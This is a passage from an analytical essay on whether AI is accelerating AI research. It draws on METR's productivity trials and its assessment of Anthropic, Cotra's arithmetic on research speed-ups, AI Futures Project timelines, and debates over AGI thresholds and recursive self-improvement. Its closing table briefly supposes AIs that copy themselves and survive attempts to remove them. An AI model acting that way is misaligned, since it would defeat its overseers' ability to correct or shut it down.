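Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Period | What researchers or companies measured | Result with AI |
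|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Time that experienced developers took over a task | 19% longer |
| From August 2025 | The same measure, for ten of those developers | 18% shorter |
| From August 2025 | The same measure, for 47 new developers | 4% shorter |
| March 2026 | Value of people's work, by their own estimate | 2 times as high |
| April to June 2026 | Code that Anthropic's contributors added per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times as much |
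| October 2025 to October 2026 | Progress of Anthropic's models, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 times as fast |

The first three rows come from METR's trials with open-source programmers. The later results are compatible with no speed-up, since the margin of error for the returning developers runs from task times 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. But they probably understate the benefit, because the tasks developers held back were often the ones AI would have helped with most. METR also had trouble recording how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

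The fourth row comes from a survey that METR (2026) published in May. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. They reported a larger gain in speed, typically 3 times, which makes sense if people use some of the time saved on less valuable work. METR doubted that the gains were so large. In the first trial, developers had thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Also in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey of its own staff, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk.

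Writing code is only part of research, so an eightfold increase in code need not mean an eightfold increase in research output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. If AI writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, part of the increase is only extra length.

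The last row avoids these problems by measuring the models rather than the people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks inside the company, about 15 staff interviews and access to internal data. Its main measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

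METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power faster, and estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The result depends on which models one includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the data with a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. But the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its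 rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The tests also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so they show less about work that requires deciding what the problem is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement of how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

Anthropic calls acceleration "dramatic" when progress is at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In August the company published a document stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*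 (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of each researcher, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to account for the whole increase in pace.

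If computing power and methods each used to supply half of all progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double while computing power's contribution stayed the same. If computing power supplied only a third, methods would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra also estimates between two and a half and three times, but widens the range to between two and three because the speed-up itself is uncertain.

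Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, finding methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed, which is better than having a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times.

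The figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption about experiments, and a smaller gain would be enough if labour mattered more than computing power. The last step in her argument bears directly on Yudkowsky's theory. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so if ideas are becoming harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. A feedback loop could therefore already be running even while progress stays at that pace.

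Forecasters have reacted strongly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little. By November, they had METR's estimates. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, which matches the conclusion of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that by November was less than 4 percent.

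They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
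| Continuing the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the rise in how much AI multiplies people's labour | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The dates also depend on the assumptions. If the model has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, it forecasts a later date for the superhuman researcher.

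That pair of figures is still the most direct evidence for compounding. The rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months fits Yudkowsky's theory, but it would also fit a single large improvement that companies have now absorbed. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though staff told METR of "signs of life". The weaker claim about speed holds, because AI has sped up AI research. Recursive self-improvement has partly happened, because AI improves the methods that produce its successors, but nobody knows whether each gain will lead to another as large.

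The kind of leap Hanson describes has not happened. AI companies are a small part of the world economy, whose output shows no sign of doubling much faster. This does not refute his theory, because machines cannot yet do most people's jobs cheaply.

### Whether AGI is the right threshold

None of these tests is about whether an AI can do everything a person can, and several people who regard AI as a transition think that is the wrong question. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the danger from evolving AI to come before AI reaches that point. Rainey's scheme for inherited AI would work with a fairly limited assistant, as long as the assistant affected which families flourished.

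Agüera y Arcas goes further and denies that AI still has a threshold to cross. He argues in the Antikythera chapter that one could date AGI to the 1940s, when the first machines learned to predict sequences, even though one of them could do little more than follow a flashlight. He also objects to using a person as the standard, because a random city dweller is unlikely to prove theorems or know how a flush toilet works, and the achievements people compare AI with belong to humanity as a whole.

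This is a good argument against naming an exact day for AGI's arrival, but a vague boundary can still matter. A child who is fluent in a language can do things that a beginner cannot, even though nobody can name the day the child became fluent.

Generality matters most for speed. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and a person does the rest, the job can go at most ten times as fast. At 99 percent, the limit is 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up the job more than automating all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's leap depends on automating the tasks in AI research, so an AI could set it off while being poor at plumbing or law. Hanson's leap depends on automating the tasks in most of the economy, which is much closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

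Lifland and colleagues distinguish a superhuman researcher from an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give the second a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They expect AI research to be automated first, and that automation to help produce the more general system.

Generality also affects control. An AI that could do only mathematics could direct only mathematical thinking, whereas Turchin's next level would have to cover thinking or culture much more broadly. Generality has little to do with heredity or individuality. Mitochondria became parts of a larger individual without any intelligence, and a company could rent out an AGI and retrain it every few months without ever making it part of anything that reproduces.

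| Definition of the transition | Verdict on the AI of 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A new level of control over human thinking or culture | Partly met | AI regularly chooses the goals of research or government, and people follow them |
| A new way of storing and passing on information | Met | New models turn out to gain nothing lasting from their predecessors' weights or output |
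| A new individual whose parts can reproduce only together | Not met | Families, companies or teams of AIs can reproduce only as a unit, and pass on their differences |
| Evolution of AI in an open environment | Not met | AIs that copy themselves survive attempts to remove them, and their descendants diverge |
| A new computational architecture that makes new abilities possible | Partly met | An AI reorganises its own flow of information, and its successors learn things that earlier versions could not |
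| AI makes AI research faster | Met | Better data trace the recent speed-up to something other than AI |
| Recursive self-improvement | Partly met | The speed-up keeps growing as AI takes over more research, or levels off despite it |
| A new mode of economic growth | Not met | The world economy starts to double in a few years or less |
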